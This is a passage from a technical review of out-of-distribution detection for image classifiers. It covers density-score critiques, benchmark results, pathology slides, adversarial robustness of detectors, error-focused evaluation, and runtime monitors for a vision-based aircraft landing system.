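and a model of normal data says nothing about the numerator. If OOD inputs were spread evenly over the input space, the numerator would be constant and density would be the best possible score. But an even spread depends on the units: lengths spread evenly in metres are not spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The ratio does not change with the units, while density alone does.

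Li and colleagues illustrate the gap with numbers on a line. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the normal inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score, although an input at 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Its AUROC is about 85.5%. Ranking inputs as more likely to be OOD the larger they are gives 92.1%, the highest possible, even though this ranking corresponds to an absurd density model centred infinitely far to the left. The ranking works because its designer knows which side the OOD inputs are on. If they were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would be 7.9%.

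Real features gave a similar result. The Mahalanobis score amounts to a density model with one bell-shaped cloud per class. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured shape of the clouds with spheres. The model fitted in-distribution data less and less well, but it detected ImageNet-OOD better at every step.

Earlier density models showed the problem more plainly. Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues found that more recent generative models do not solve the problem. A Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting iNaturalist images as out-of-distribution but failed badly on Textures. It could accurately restore noisy pictures of textures it had never seen, so the quality of its reconstructions did not distinguish them from ImageNet images.

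Raw density may also reflect details that nobody cares about. Suppose the normal data are half dogs, of 1,000 equally common breeds, and half cats, of ten. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate any dog as 100 times less probable than any cat. Some researchers use typicality instead of density, which means checking whether an input resembles the bulk of the data in some summary statistic. The result then depends on which statistic they choose. In a high-dimensional bell curve, the centre has the highest density, but almost all samples lie at about the same large distance from it. A test based on that distance would therefore flag the centre as unusual, while a test based on the average of the coordinates would not.

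Li and colleagues conclude that detectors should at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. However, the learnability theorems show that normal data alone cannot determine that probability. Every detector needs an assumption about OOD inputs, so the criticism that current scores rely on a proxy would also apply to any replacement. It is more useful to judge a detector by how well its proxy works on the inputs it actually receives.

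### Where the scores work

Common detectors work well on many benchmarks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) paired a strong ImageNet classifier, EVA02-L, with 21 post-hoc detectors. The table gives the miss rate, in per cent, of the best detector on each dataset at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. Mahalanobis++ is the version of the Mahalanobis score that rescales features to length one, and NECO is another feature score.

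| OOD images | Best detector | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | ViM | 1.2 |
| OpenImage-O | Mahalanobis++ | 5.8 |
| NINCO | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-OOD | NECO | 18.8 |
| Textures | Mahalanobis++ | 21.2 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an operator would have to choose one detector before seeing any OOD images. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K, so its training data probably included many of the ImageNet-OOD classes. Even so, an operator who expects pictures of unfamiliar plants has little reason to worry about the critique.

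The 655 images in the last row come from ImageNet's own validation set, where they carry wrong labels. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled as an electric ray. Annotators checked each image and assigned it to one of 522 classes outside ImageNet-1K. Every pairing of the eight classifiers and 21 detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested missed at least 64.4% of them. These images are an unusually hard sample because people had already mistaken them for examples of ImageNet classes. But they also lack the differences in style or camera that can separate OOD images collected elsewhere from ImageNet, and that a detector may pick up on.

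Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried vision-language models, which place images and text in a shared space. The score is the share of an image's similarity that goes to the names of known classes rather than to a list of other names. When a language model suggested the other names, the best system still missed 51% of the images. When the list contained the 522 correct names, it missed 6%. The representation therefore contained enough information to tell the images apart, but the detector had lacked the correct names.

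Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same gap in 19 tests on seven datasets. A linear reader trained with labels for both normal and OOD inputs separated them with AUROCs of 87% to 100%, but no detector fitted to normal data alone closed the gap. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the reader reached 88% and the detectors 51% to 60%. Balachandran also warns against blaming poor results on the score too quickly. One detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on office memos, worse than guessing, because the benchmark counted memos as OOD although the classifier had trained on them. When the classifier was retrained without memos, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

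Novel classes are especially hard to detect when the images otherwise resemble the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested classifiers trained on images from a single domain. One detector missed about 1% of images from other domains but 81% of images of unfamiliar classes from the same domain, a problem the paper calls "largely unsolved".

### Pathology slides

Hospitals routinely face this harder case, because a rare disease appears on the same kind of slide as a common one. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 standard detectors with a new method, ZIO, on over 14,700 slides from five collections. In the main tests, the classifier had to distinguish the two most common types of lung cancer.

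All the detectors used the same embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed by a large pathology model trained on images and text. For the standard detectors, Kahya and colleagues trained a classifier on the embeddings and computed scores from it. ZIO works without a classifier. For each of the two cancers, it averages the embedding of the cancer's name with that of a single example slide. A new slide's score is the similarity between its embedding and the closer of the two averages. The table gives AUROCs, in per cent, for other conditions in lung tissue.

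| OOD slides | ZIO | Mahalanobis | ViM | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cancerous findings | 97.6 | 72.3 | 73.8 | 75.2 |
| Benign conditions that resemble cancer | 97.3 | 74.4 | 79.4 | 81.8 |
| Rare lung cancers | 87.0 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 69.4 |

Outlier exposure used kidney cancer slides as its training outliers. It was the best of the standard methods on non-cancerous tissue but the worst of these three on rare lung cancers, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that its benefits depend on which outliers the designer picks.

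The results also support their account of why classifier scores fail. On pancreatic cancer slides, MSP had an AUROC of 80.9% and Mahalanobis 91.1%. ZIO's image part alone, with one example slide per class and no trained classifier, reached 94.0%, and adding the names raised this to 96.6%. The embeddings therefore held information that the standard scores did not capture. ZIO is still far from a complete safeguard, since at the 95% threshold it missed 19% of the pancreatic cancers and 38% of the uterine ones.

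### Small deliberate changes

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to fool the detector. An attacker who can see the network's internals can adjust each pixel slightly to raise the score. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked detectors for CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels. MSP's AUROC fell to 4%, meaning that it almost always scored the altered OOD images as more familiar than normal ones. An attacker can also make normal images look strange, which would send human reviewers many false alarms.

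Their defence, ROSS, makes 25 copies of the input with random noise and scores each one. It takes the median score m and the typical deviation from it, v, on the assumption that scores for OOD inputs vary more. With t set so that 95% of normal inputs have a median above it, the final score is

s(x) = min(m, t) + max(0, m − t) × (1 + λ/v)

where λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. An input scores at least t exactly when its median does, so the bonus affects decisions only if the operator chooses a threshold above t.

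Under the strongest attacks, ROSS had AUROCs of 51% to 59% on CIFAR-10, depending on the underlying score and the direction of the attack. These are much better than 4% but not much better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC stayed below 50%. Adding more noise improves protection only up to a point and lowers ordinary performance, as the table shows for one underlying score on CIFAR-10 (AUROC, in per cent).

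| Noise level | No attack | OOD images altered to look familiar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 (used in the main tests) | 84.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 50.5 |

Stoica and colleagues measured robustness against particular attacks and did not prove that other attacks would fail. Most of their attacks targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS itself. They also tried one attack on ROSS, using smaller changes, and found it weaker, but a stronger one may exist.

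A real certificate is possible for a system that decides by majority vote over noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives the standard result. With only two possible answers, the decision cannot change as long as the total change to the input, measured as a straight-line distance, is below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the noise level, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority's answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into standard deviations of a bell curve.

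At threshold t, ROSS is close to such a vote, because the median passes when most of the copies do. But the certificate would be small. Even if all 25 copies passed, the operator could be 95% confident only that p is at least 0.887, which gives R = 0.12 at a noise level of 0.1. That covers a change of only about half a brightness level in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Changing every value by 8/255, or eight brightness levels, moves the image a distance of 1.74.

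*Fortifying Time Series* (2026) derives a smoothing certificate for an anomaly detector on time-series data. Such a certificate guarantees only that small changes to the input won't change the detector's decision, whether or not the decision is right. If a detector confidently but wrongly accepts a picture of an elephant, the certificate guarantees that it will also accept slightly altered copies.

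## An experiment with a perfect detector

Suppose a detector rejected every OOD input and accepted every in-distribution one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked whether a classifier paired with this detector would be safe. They found that it often would not, because the classifier also misclassifies some in-distribution inputs, and the detector accepts all of them.

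Their argument is that a detector attached to a classifier is there to stop wrong answers, so researchers should test it on that task. The scope of a classifier f is the set of inputs it gets right:

scope of f = {x : f(x) is the correct answer for x}

Every other input is out-of-model-scope, and a perfect out-of-model-scope detector rejects exactly those inputs. This definition avoids having to decide where the training distribution ends, but it depends on the classifier. If a hospital retrains its classifier, some scans enter the scope and others leave it, even though the scans haven't changed. The same detectors can be used for OOD and out-of-model-scope detection, since only the definition of a mistake differs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft landing, calls out-of-model-scope detection an important refinement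 of OOD detection.

### Two mismatches

A perfect OOD detector rejects some inputs that the classifier would get right and accepts some that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues illustrated both with a ResNet-34 classifier that was right on 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images. They brightened the images by different factors and measured the classifier's accuracy again.

Recall is the share of the classifier's errors that the detector rejects. Precision is the share of rejected inputs on which the classifier was wrong. The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracies if the detector receives equal numbers of original and brightened images and rejects all the brightened ones. All figures are in per cent.

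| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4 | 19.6 | 75.7 |
| 3 | 55.2 | 44.8 | 87.7 |
| 4 | 37.9 | 62.1 | 90.8 |

At a factor of 2, the detector rejects about four correct predictions for every error it stops. It also misses the quarter of the errors that occur on the original images. Counting the slightly brighter images as in-distribution would make the detector accept all of them, including the fifth that the classifier gets wrong.

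### The 54 scenarios

For the main experiment, Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN as in-distribution data. They paired each with nine OOD sets:

- three sets of images from novel classes;
- three covariate shifts (brighter, blurred and pixelated images);
- three sets of adversarial images, with small deliberate changes meant to make the classifier fail.

The experiment covered 54 scenarios across two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet. The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could use those labels to simulate a perfect detector's decisions without building one.

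For novel classes, precision was always 1, because the classifier had no correct label to choose. But the median recall over the 18 novel-class scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the perfect detector accepted more than 7% of the images the classifier got wrong. Recall was lower for covariate shifts and adversarial changes. Precision was lower too, because the classifier labeled many of the rejected images correctly.

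### How the result depends on the mix

These percentages depend heavily on how the test sets were put together. Let ρ be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let e_in and e_out be the classifier's error rates on in-distribution and OOD inputs. A perfect OOD detector then has

recall = ρ·e_out / (ρ·e_out + (1 − ρ)·e_in), precision = e_out

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas et al., 2024) used the same pretrained networks and reports accuracies of 92% to 93% on CIFAR-10, 88% to 89% on SVHN and 73% on CIFAR-100. If half the inputs belong to novel classes, the formula gives a recall of about 93%, 90% and 79% respectively. The detector is perfect in all three cases, so recall differs only because the classifier's accuracy does.

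The next table uses the earlier example of 10,000 inputs and a classifier that is right on 95% of normal ones, but now with a perfect detector.

| Share of novel inputs | Errors without a detector | Errors stopped | Recall | Error rate on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 595 | 100 | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 1,450 | 1,000 | 69% | 5% |
| 50% | 5,250 | 5,000 | 95% | 5% |

In a deployment where 1% of inputs are novel, the perfect detector stops only a sixth of the errors. A benchmark in which half the images are novel therefore makes the detector look far more protective than it would be in that deployment.

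The last column is more useful to an operator. With a perfect detector, the error rate on accepted inputs is the classifier's ordinary error rate, here 5%, whatever the mix. The imperfect detector in the original example had already reached 5.2%. An operator who needs an error rate below 5% has to improve the classifier or find a detector that also catches the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

### Which detectors catch errors

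Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors: MSP and energy, each with and without ReAct; Mahalanobis; and Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the features of the training examples. They compared each pair twice, first with OOD inputs as the target for rejection and then with the prediction model's errors. The rankings changed with the target. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs, and the benefit of ReAct was clearest when the target was errors.

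Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made a similar criticism at about the same time in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. In their tests, no published method beat plain softmax confidence (MSP) across a realistic range of shifts, and the methods from OOD research did best only on novel classes that looked very different from the training data. They measured the error rate on accepted inputs, averaged over all possible thresholds. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, MSP had a rate of 1.4% on ordinary test images and 6.9% on corrupted ones, compared with 2.1% and 8.3% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis did better when the test included novel classes from TinyImageNet, at 22.2%, against 25.5% for MSP.

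They also found that rounding put MSP at a disadvantage in many comparisons. A computer using the usual 32-bit precision stores a confidence very close to 1 as exactly 1, which creates ties between inputs that the score should rank. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, these ties lowered the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 94.9% to 85.9%.

The pattern still holds for newer networks. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 20 scores on ImageNet classifiers, using corrupted images, artistic renditions and difficult natural photographs of known classes. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for separating right answers from wrong ones, and includes CANARY, the method the paper introduces.

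| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.3 | 80.7 | 77.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.4 |
| ASH | 65.7 | 75.9 | 57.8 |
| CANARY | 85.5 | 85.8 | 84.1 |

ASH beat MSP on ImageNet's OOD sets but does much worse than MSP here. On the vision transformer, two of the distance scores are no better than guessing. But none of these test images belongs to a novel class, so the table doesn't measure how well the scores detect novel classes, which is what most of them were designed to do.

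CANARY combines MSP with a distance. It removes the directions in which the training features vary most, because Shin and Kim found that these mostly repeat what MSP measures. It then computes how far the input lies from training examples of the predicted class in the remaining directions. It ranked errors at least as well as MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, across five networks, by a measure that corrects for the classifier's accuracy. The gains are small where MSP already works well, and CANARY cannot flag an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

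### Leaving out the classifier's own mistakes

CANARY learns what is familiar only from training images that the classifier labels correctly, an idea Guérin and colleagues had already tested. Designers usually fit a detector to all the training data, including images the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues' ResNet-34, for example, mislabeled 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. It makes little sense to teach a detector that these images are safe if its purpose is to catch errors.

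A few such images can strongly affect a detector like Outside-the-Box, since a single outlying example stretches the whole box. When Guérin and colleagues left them out, a simple version of the detector caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, while its average precision stayed at 68%. The gain is modest but statistically significant across the 54 scenarios, and leaving the images out takes almost no extra work.

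### Why novel classes remain a separate problem

There are good reasons to keep OOD detection as a goal of its own, at least for novel classes, rather than treat it as a stand-in for catching errors, as Guérin and colleagues do. A classifier trained only to tell horses from giraffes will misclassify every elephant, however well it is trained. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, accordingly describes the usual task as rejecting novel classes. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also define the detector's target by the classifier's errors, but they still require the detector to reject every input from a novel class. They report results separately for novel classes, errors under covariate shift and ordinary errors, and the best method differed among the three.

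Labelled errors may also be unavailable. Guérin and colleagues point out that errors are easy to count on benchmarks, where every image has a label. An operator who has just installed a new camera has no labels for its pictures and may have to pay experts for them. Sometimes there is no classification task. Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, built a detector from unlabelled normal images by sorting them into clusters and treating the clusters as classes. Classification error is undefined in such cases, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that an outlier label is then the natural target.

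Even an operator who cares only about errors needs some estimate of how likely an input is to be OOD. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for rejecting both ordinary errors and OOD inputs. It rejects x when

a·r(x) + b·p(x | OOD) / p(x | normal) > c

where r(x) is the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong if x is a normal input, and a, b and c depend on the costs of the different mistakes and the number of rejections the operator can afford. MSP estimates only the first term. OOD detectors aim at the second, although the previous section showed how far common scores are from estimating it.

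The elephant example shows why the first term isn't enough. Suppose that 60% of incoming pictures that look like a particular blurry one show elephants, 38% show giraffes and 2% show horses. A classifier trained only on horses and giraffes divides its probability between those two classes. Its confidence in "giraffe" is 38/(38 + 2), or 95%, so MSP accepts a picture that probably shows an elephant. The confidence is a correct estimate for the training distribution, and more training data of the same kind would not lower it.

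In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) derived a rule of the same form for a slightly different objective. They proved that, without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm can learn the best rule from in-distribution data alone. This result extends the learnability results of Fang and colleagues to the joint problem. Their method estimates the second term from an unlabelled mixture of in-distribution and OOD inputs, such as those an operator might record during deployment. Rejectron uses the same kind of data.

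### Two scores with two thresholds

A simpler way to use both kinds of information is to give each its own threshold. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if an OOD score and a confidence score both pass. They measure the result with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of all in-distribution inputs that get a right answer. An accepted OOD input counts as a mistake.

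For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, MSP alone had an F1 of 67.4 with near-OOD test images and 57.0 with far-OOD ones. Adding the best second score for each raised these to 67.7 and 59.2. On ImageNet, with another network, the gains were about 0.2 and 0.6. Some gain is almost guaranteed, because the comparison uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, and a second threshold set low enough rejects nothing. So the tiny gains on near-OOD images are fairly strong evidence that current OOD scores add little to MSP there.

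Better training helped more. Li, Sha and colleagues combined several known techniques, including training on blended and distorted images, into a recipe called SURE+. It raised the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%, and MSP alone then had an F1 of 70.7 on the near-OOD test and 61.4 on the far-OOD test. Part of the F1 gain comes directly from accuracy, since a more accurate classifier has more correct answers to accept.

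### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

All these F1 figures assume that the operator knows the best thresholds. Guérin and colleagues made a similar assumption when they compared real detectors. Dang and colleagues, a team that included Guérin, examined what happens when the operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which threat will arrive. They used four detectors on six classifiers and the same nine kinds of threat, which gave 216 cases. In each case they set the threshold on four different tuning sets:

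- in-distribution images only;
- in-distribution images and examples of the threat that would arrive;
- in-distribution images and examples of the eight other threats;
- all of these together.

The choice of what to optimise turned out to matter. Dang and colleagues first used F1, now the harmonic mean of precision and recall for catching errors, but in 116 of 864 runs it led to a threshold that rejected everything. This can happen when errors dominate the tuning set. If the classifier is wrong on 80% of the images, a detector that rejects them all has a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%, for an apparently excellent F1 of 89%. They therefore tried two alternatives, F1 on a rebalanced tuning set and the g-mean:

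g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of right answers accepted)

The g-mean is zero for a detector that rejects everything. Thresholds chosen with it kept more correct answers but caught fewer errors than those chosen with the rebalanced F1.

Knowing the threat in advance gave the best thresholds. Adding the eight other threats was a poor substitute because they ranged from barely visible changes that fooled the classifier to obvious distortions that it handled correctly, so the scores of right and wrong answers spread out and overlapped. When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using only in-distribution data and maximising the g-mean. This requires labels for the in-distribution images, because the operator has to know which ones the classifier gets wrong. A threshold that accepts 95% of right answers did worse on both F1 and the g-mean, although it rejected fewer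 right answers.

Li, Sha and colleagues had the same difficulty with two thresholds, which they tuned for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. When they tested the system with handwritten digits as the OOD data instead, its F1 was 26.0. This was slightly better than with either score alone, but the best pair of thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9. The confidence threshold in that pair was 0.37, compared with 0.93 when tuned with CIFAR-10.

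## Monitoring a vision-based aircraft landing system

Before a new aircraft system can fly, its developer must convince an assessor that it is safe, and a detector's test results may be part of that argument. Two papers from 2026 apply detectors to vision-based landing, in which a computer works out an aircraft's position from camera images of the runway.

A neural network finds the runway in the image, and the system calculates the camera's position by comparing the network's output with the runway's known dimensions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested a network that draws a box around the runway. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) used one that locates its four corners. From several kilometres away, a runway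 may be less than ten pixels wide. An error of more than two pixels can then shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the direction of flight.

### After a rejection

Neither paper specifies what the aircraft should do after the monitor (the usual word for a detector in safety engineering) rejects an image. The crew could continue with another source of position, such as satellite navigation or a radio landing aid, or they could go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again.

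A false alarm does little harm if a good alternative is available. If it forces a go-around, the aircraft burns more fuel, the landing is delayed, and the crew has extra work at a busy moment. Pilots who see many false alarms may also stop taking them seriously. A missed detection leaves a wrong position in the system. The crew may have time to notice the error three miles out, but probably not just before touchdown.

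One rejected image does not have to end an approach, because the camera keeps supplying new ones. Suppose a monitor rejects 39% of the images that the network gets right. If rejections were independent, the monitor would reject ten such images in a row only about once in 12,000 times. But neighbouring images show the same runway in the same light, so a false alarm or a miss on one image makes the same error more likely on the next.

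### Three kinds of monitor

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Dario and colleagues' ODD for the landing system requires distinctive runway markings, a fully visible runway and clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft must also be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) and limits the aircraft's angle to the runway and its roll, pitch and yaw.

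An ODD monitor checks such conditions with fixed rules, which engineers can verify directly. It needs a written specification and readings from other instruments, such as satellite navigation, but no training examples. In the experiment, the monitor checked only the cone because the dataset contains no weather records.

The OOD monitor needs the training images but not their labels. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a curve to the training values of each property and set limits that exclude the extremes. The monitor rejects a new image if any of the four values falls outside its limits. Because the limits come from the training images and not from a separate calibration set, the conformal guarantee on false alarms does not apply.

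Dario and colleagues argue that an OOD monitor should examine only the input, never the network's features or outputs. An odd pattern in the features might come from a strange image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly. Under this definition, MSP, energy and Mahalanobis scores count as out-of-model-scope monitoring, not OOD monitoring. Out-of-model-scope monitoring looks for signs that the network is wrong, whatever the cause.

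The out-of-model-scope monitor in the experiment was a version of Outside-the-Box. Dario and colleagues drew its boxes around values from the last layer before the output, using only the network's correct detections on the training images. Developers need labelled images and access to the inside of the network to build the monitor, and they have to rebuild it whenever they retrain the network.

The three monitors work in sequence. The ODD and OOD monitors check the image before the network runs, and the out-of-model-scope monitor checks the result.

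### Results on new runways

Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public dataset of runway images, and kept only the 64% of its 12,212 training images that were inside the approach cone. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used another 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways and included some images from outside the cone.

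A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a false box. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. (The paper also reports that the network found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, that implies at least 21.9% wrong images, so the two figures don't quite agree.)

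The paper gives each result as a share of all images. The table converts these shares into percentages of the images the model got wrong and of those it got right, and adds the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 23 | 20 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 20 | 19 | 19.9 |
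| Out-of-model-scope | 20 | 8 | 18.1 |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 37 | 25 | 17.6 |
| All three | 48 | 39 | 17.7 |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combination stops far more errors than any single monitor. However, combining monitors that rejected images at random would also stop more errors. The three monitors together rejected 41% of the images and stopped 48% of the errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have stopped 41%.

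Most of the advantage over chance comes from the out-of-model-scope monitor, which rejected images the model got wrong more than twice as often as images it got right. The OOD monitor rejected both at almost the same rate. Adding it to the other two monitors caught more errors but also rejected so many correct answers that the error rate on accepted images did not improve.

The ODD monitor is still useful because it is meant to keep the system within the conditions its designers planned for, and a correct answer from outside the cone may be luck. The OOD monitor is harder to defend on these images because it rejected almost a fifth of them, and its rejections had little relation to whether the network was right.

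### Results on damaged images

In another test, Dario and colleagues altered the same 2,212 images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position did not change, so the ODD monitor could not respond, even though their definition of the ODD excludes fog. A monitor that checked the whole definition would need a weather sensor or some way of recognising fog in the image.

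The table shows six of the 15 conditions, in per cent.

| Corruption | Network wrong | Images the OOD monitor rejected | Errors it stopped | Images the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected | Errors it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28 | 81 | 85 | 15 | 23 |
| Fog, heavy | 29 | 95 | 96 | 17 | 27 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39 | 19 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Defocus blur, heavy | 62 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 21 |
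| Noise, mild | 32 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 12 |
| Noise, heavy | 82 | 100 | 100 | 13 | 6 |

The two monitors' results differ most on noisy images. With mild noise, the OOD monitor rejected practically every image, although the network was right on 68% of them. Rejecting every image was much more reasonable with heavy noise, but the out-of-model-scope monitor accepted 87% of those images and stopped only 6% of the errors. This may be because the out-of-model-scope monitor checks the boxes the network draws, so it may have nothing to check if noise hides the runway and the network draws no box.

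The OOD monitor did not detect the frosted blur. At medium severity, the blur almost doubled the network's error rate, but the monitor still rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without it. It rejected a smaller share of the images the network got wrong (16%) than of those it got right (22%). The blur apparently leaves the four measured properties within their usual limits.

Dario and colleagues argue that the high rejection rates are acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. This argument is reasonable for heavy noise from a faulty camera, but weaker for mild brightness changes, which an aircraft may meet on many sunny days. The monitor discarded 80% of the correct answers under those changes. They also acknowledge that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

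### Checking the features inside the network

Valentin and colleagues look for evidence that the network relies on the runway rather than on incidental features of the image. They use a method from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. They test whether the network separates "content", such as runway edges and markings, from "style", such as haze and colour, and whether its predictions depend mostly on content. They don't attempt to explain the whole network.

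The network is a vision transformer, which divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and computes an embedding of 384 numbers for each one. A small final stage, with about 1,500 parameters, gives every patch a weight for each runway corner and places the corner at the weighted average of the patch centres. This stage is too simple to do much processing, so the embeddings must already contain the information needed to find the runway. On test images, the median error was 1.9 pixels. The mean was higher, at 4.4 pixels, because a minority of difficult images had large errors.

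A single number in an embedding usually has no clear meaning. Valentin and colleagues therefore used K-SVD, an algorithm that finds a set of directions, called atoms, from which it can rebuild each embedding z:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

Here dⱼ is an atom and xⱼ is its strength. At most eight of the 512 strengths can be nonzero for any one patch. Even with this limit, the atoms reproduced over 90% of the variation in a held-out sample of embeddings.

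Valentin and colleagues sorted the atoms by how much their activity varied across the four image sources in their dataset, LARDv2: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two collections of satellite images. All four sources show runway approaches, but they look different. For each atom, the researchers measured the share of patches on which it was active in each source, then divided the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. An atom active on 2% of patches in every source gets a value of zero, while one active on 8% in a single source and never in the others gets a value well above one. The researchers called the half of the atoms with the lowest values "content" and the other half "style".

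The patches that best matched selected content atoms showed threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, while those that best matched style atoms showed textures and rendering artefacts. Valentin and colleagues then estimated how much the final stage relied on each atom by multiplying the size of the atom's effect on the patch weights by its average strength. Content atoms accounted for 82% of the total estimated reliance.

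Two problems weaken this figure as evidence. A second network, trained from scratch, relied on content atoms for 80% of its total but had a median error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first, so the measure did not distinguish the better network from the worse one. Sorting by source also treats anything common to all four sources as content, so if they all show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will count as content. Valentin and colleagues point out this second problem and leave for later work the more direct test of removing individual atoms and measuring how the predictions change.

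### A different meaning of out-of-model-scope

Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor that checks each new image for the features the network needs. They call an image "out-of-model-scope" if those features are missing from the network's internal representation. Guérin and colleagues, and later Dario and colleagues, instead use the term for an input on which the model is wrong. If the network detects all the runway's features but misplaces a corner by 20 pixels, the image is in scope under the first definition but out of scope under the second.

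The monitor averages the patch embeddings, giving most weight to the patches that determined the corners, and finds which atoms are active in the result. It then computes

probability of being in scope = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + β₁a₁ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂)))

where aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise. The constant b cannot be positive and the weights βⱼ cannot be negative, so an active atom can only make acceptance more likely. Suppose b is −2. With no relevant atoms active, the probability is 12%. If two atoms with weights of 1.5 and 2 are active, it rises to 82%. Training also penalises large weights, which sets most of them to zero.

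In the reported example, the monitor used 34 atoms and had an AUROC of 96%. About 78% of the atoms were content atoms, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice. The other seven or so were style atoms, which, like the content atoms, can only count towards acceptance.

The test images were crops from LARDv2. Crops that contained the whole runway counted as in scope, and those with all four runway corners outside the crop counted as out of scope. The result shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is in the image. This is useful because the network relies on an earlier stage to find the runway and crop the image, and that stage may fail. But the test did not measure whether the monitor catches wrong answers when a runway is present. At airports with parallel runways, for example, the network might mark the corners of the wrong one. The monitor would probably accept that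 answer because the usual runway features would still be there.

After a rejection, an engineer can see which atoms were missing, which a distance score does not show. This may help diagnose the failure if the atoms represent what their example patches suggest.

### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. This issue covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and one of its worked examples is a visual landing system.

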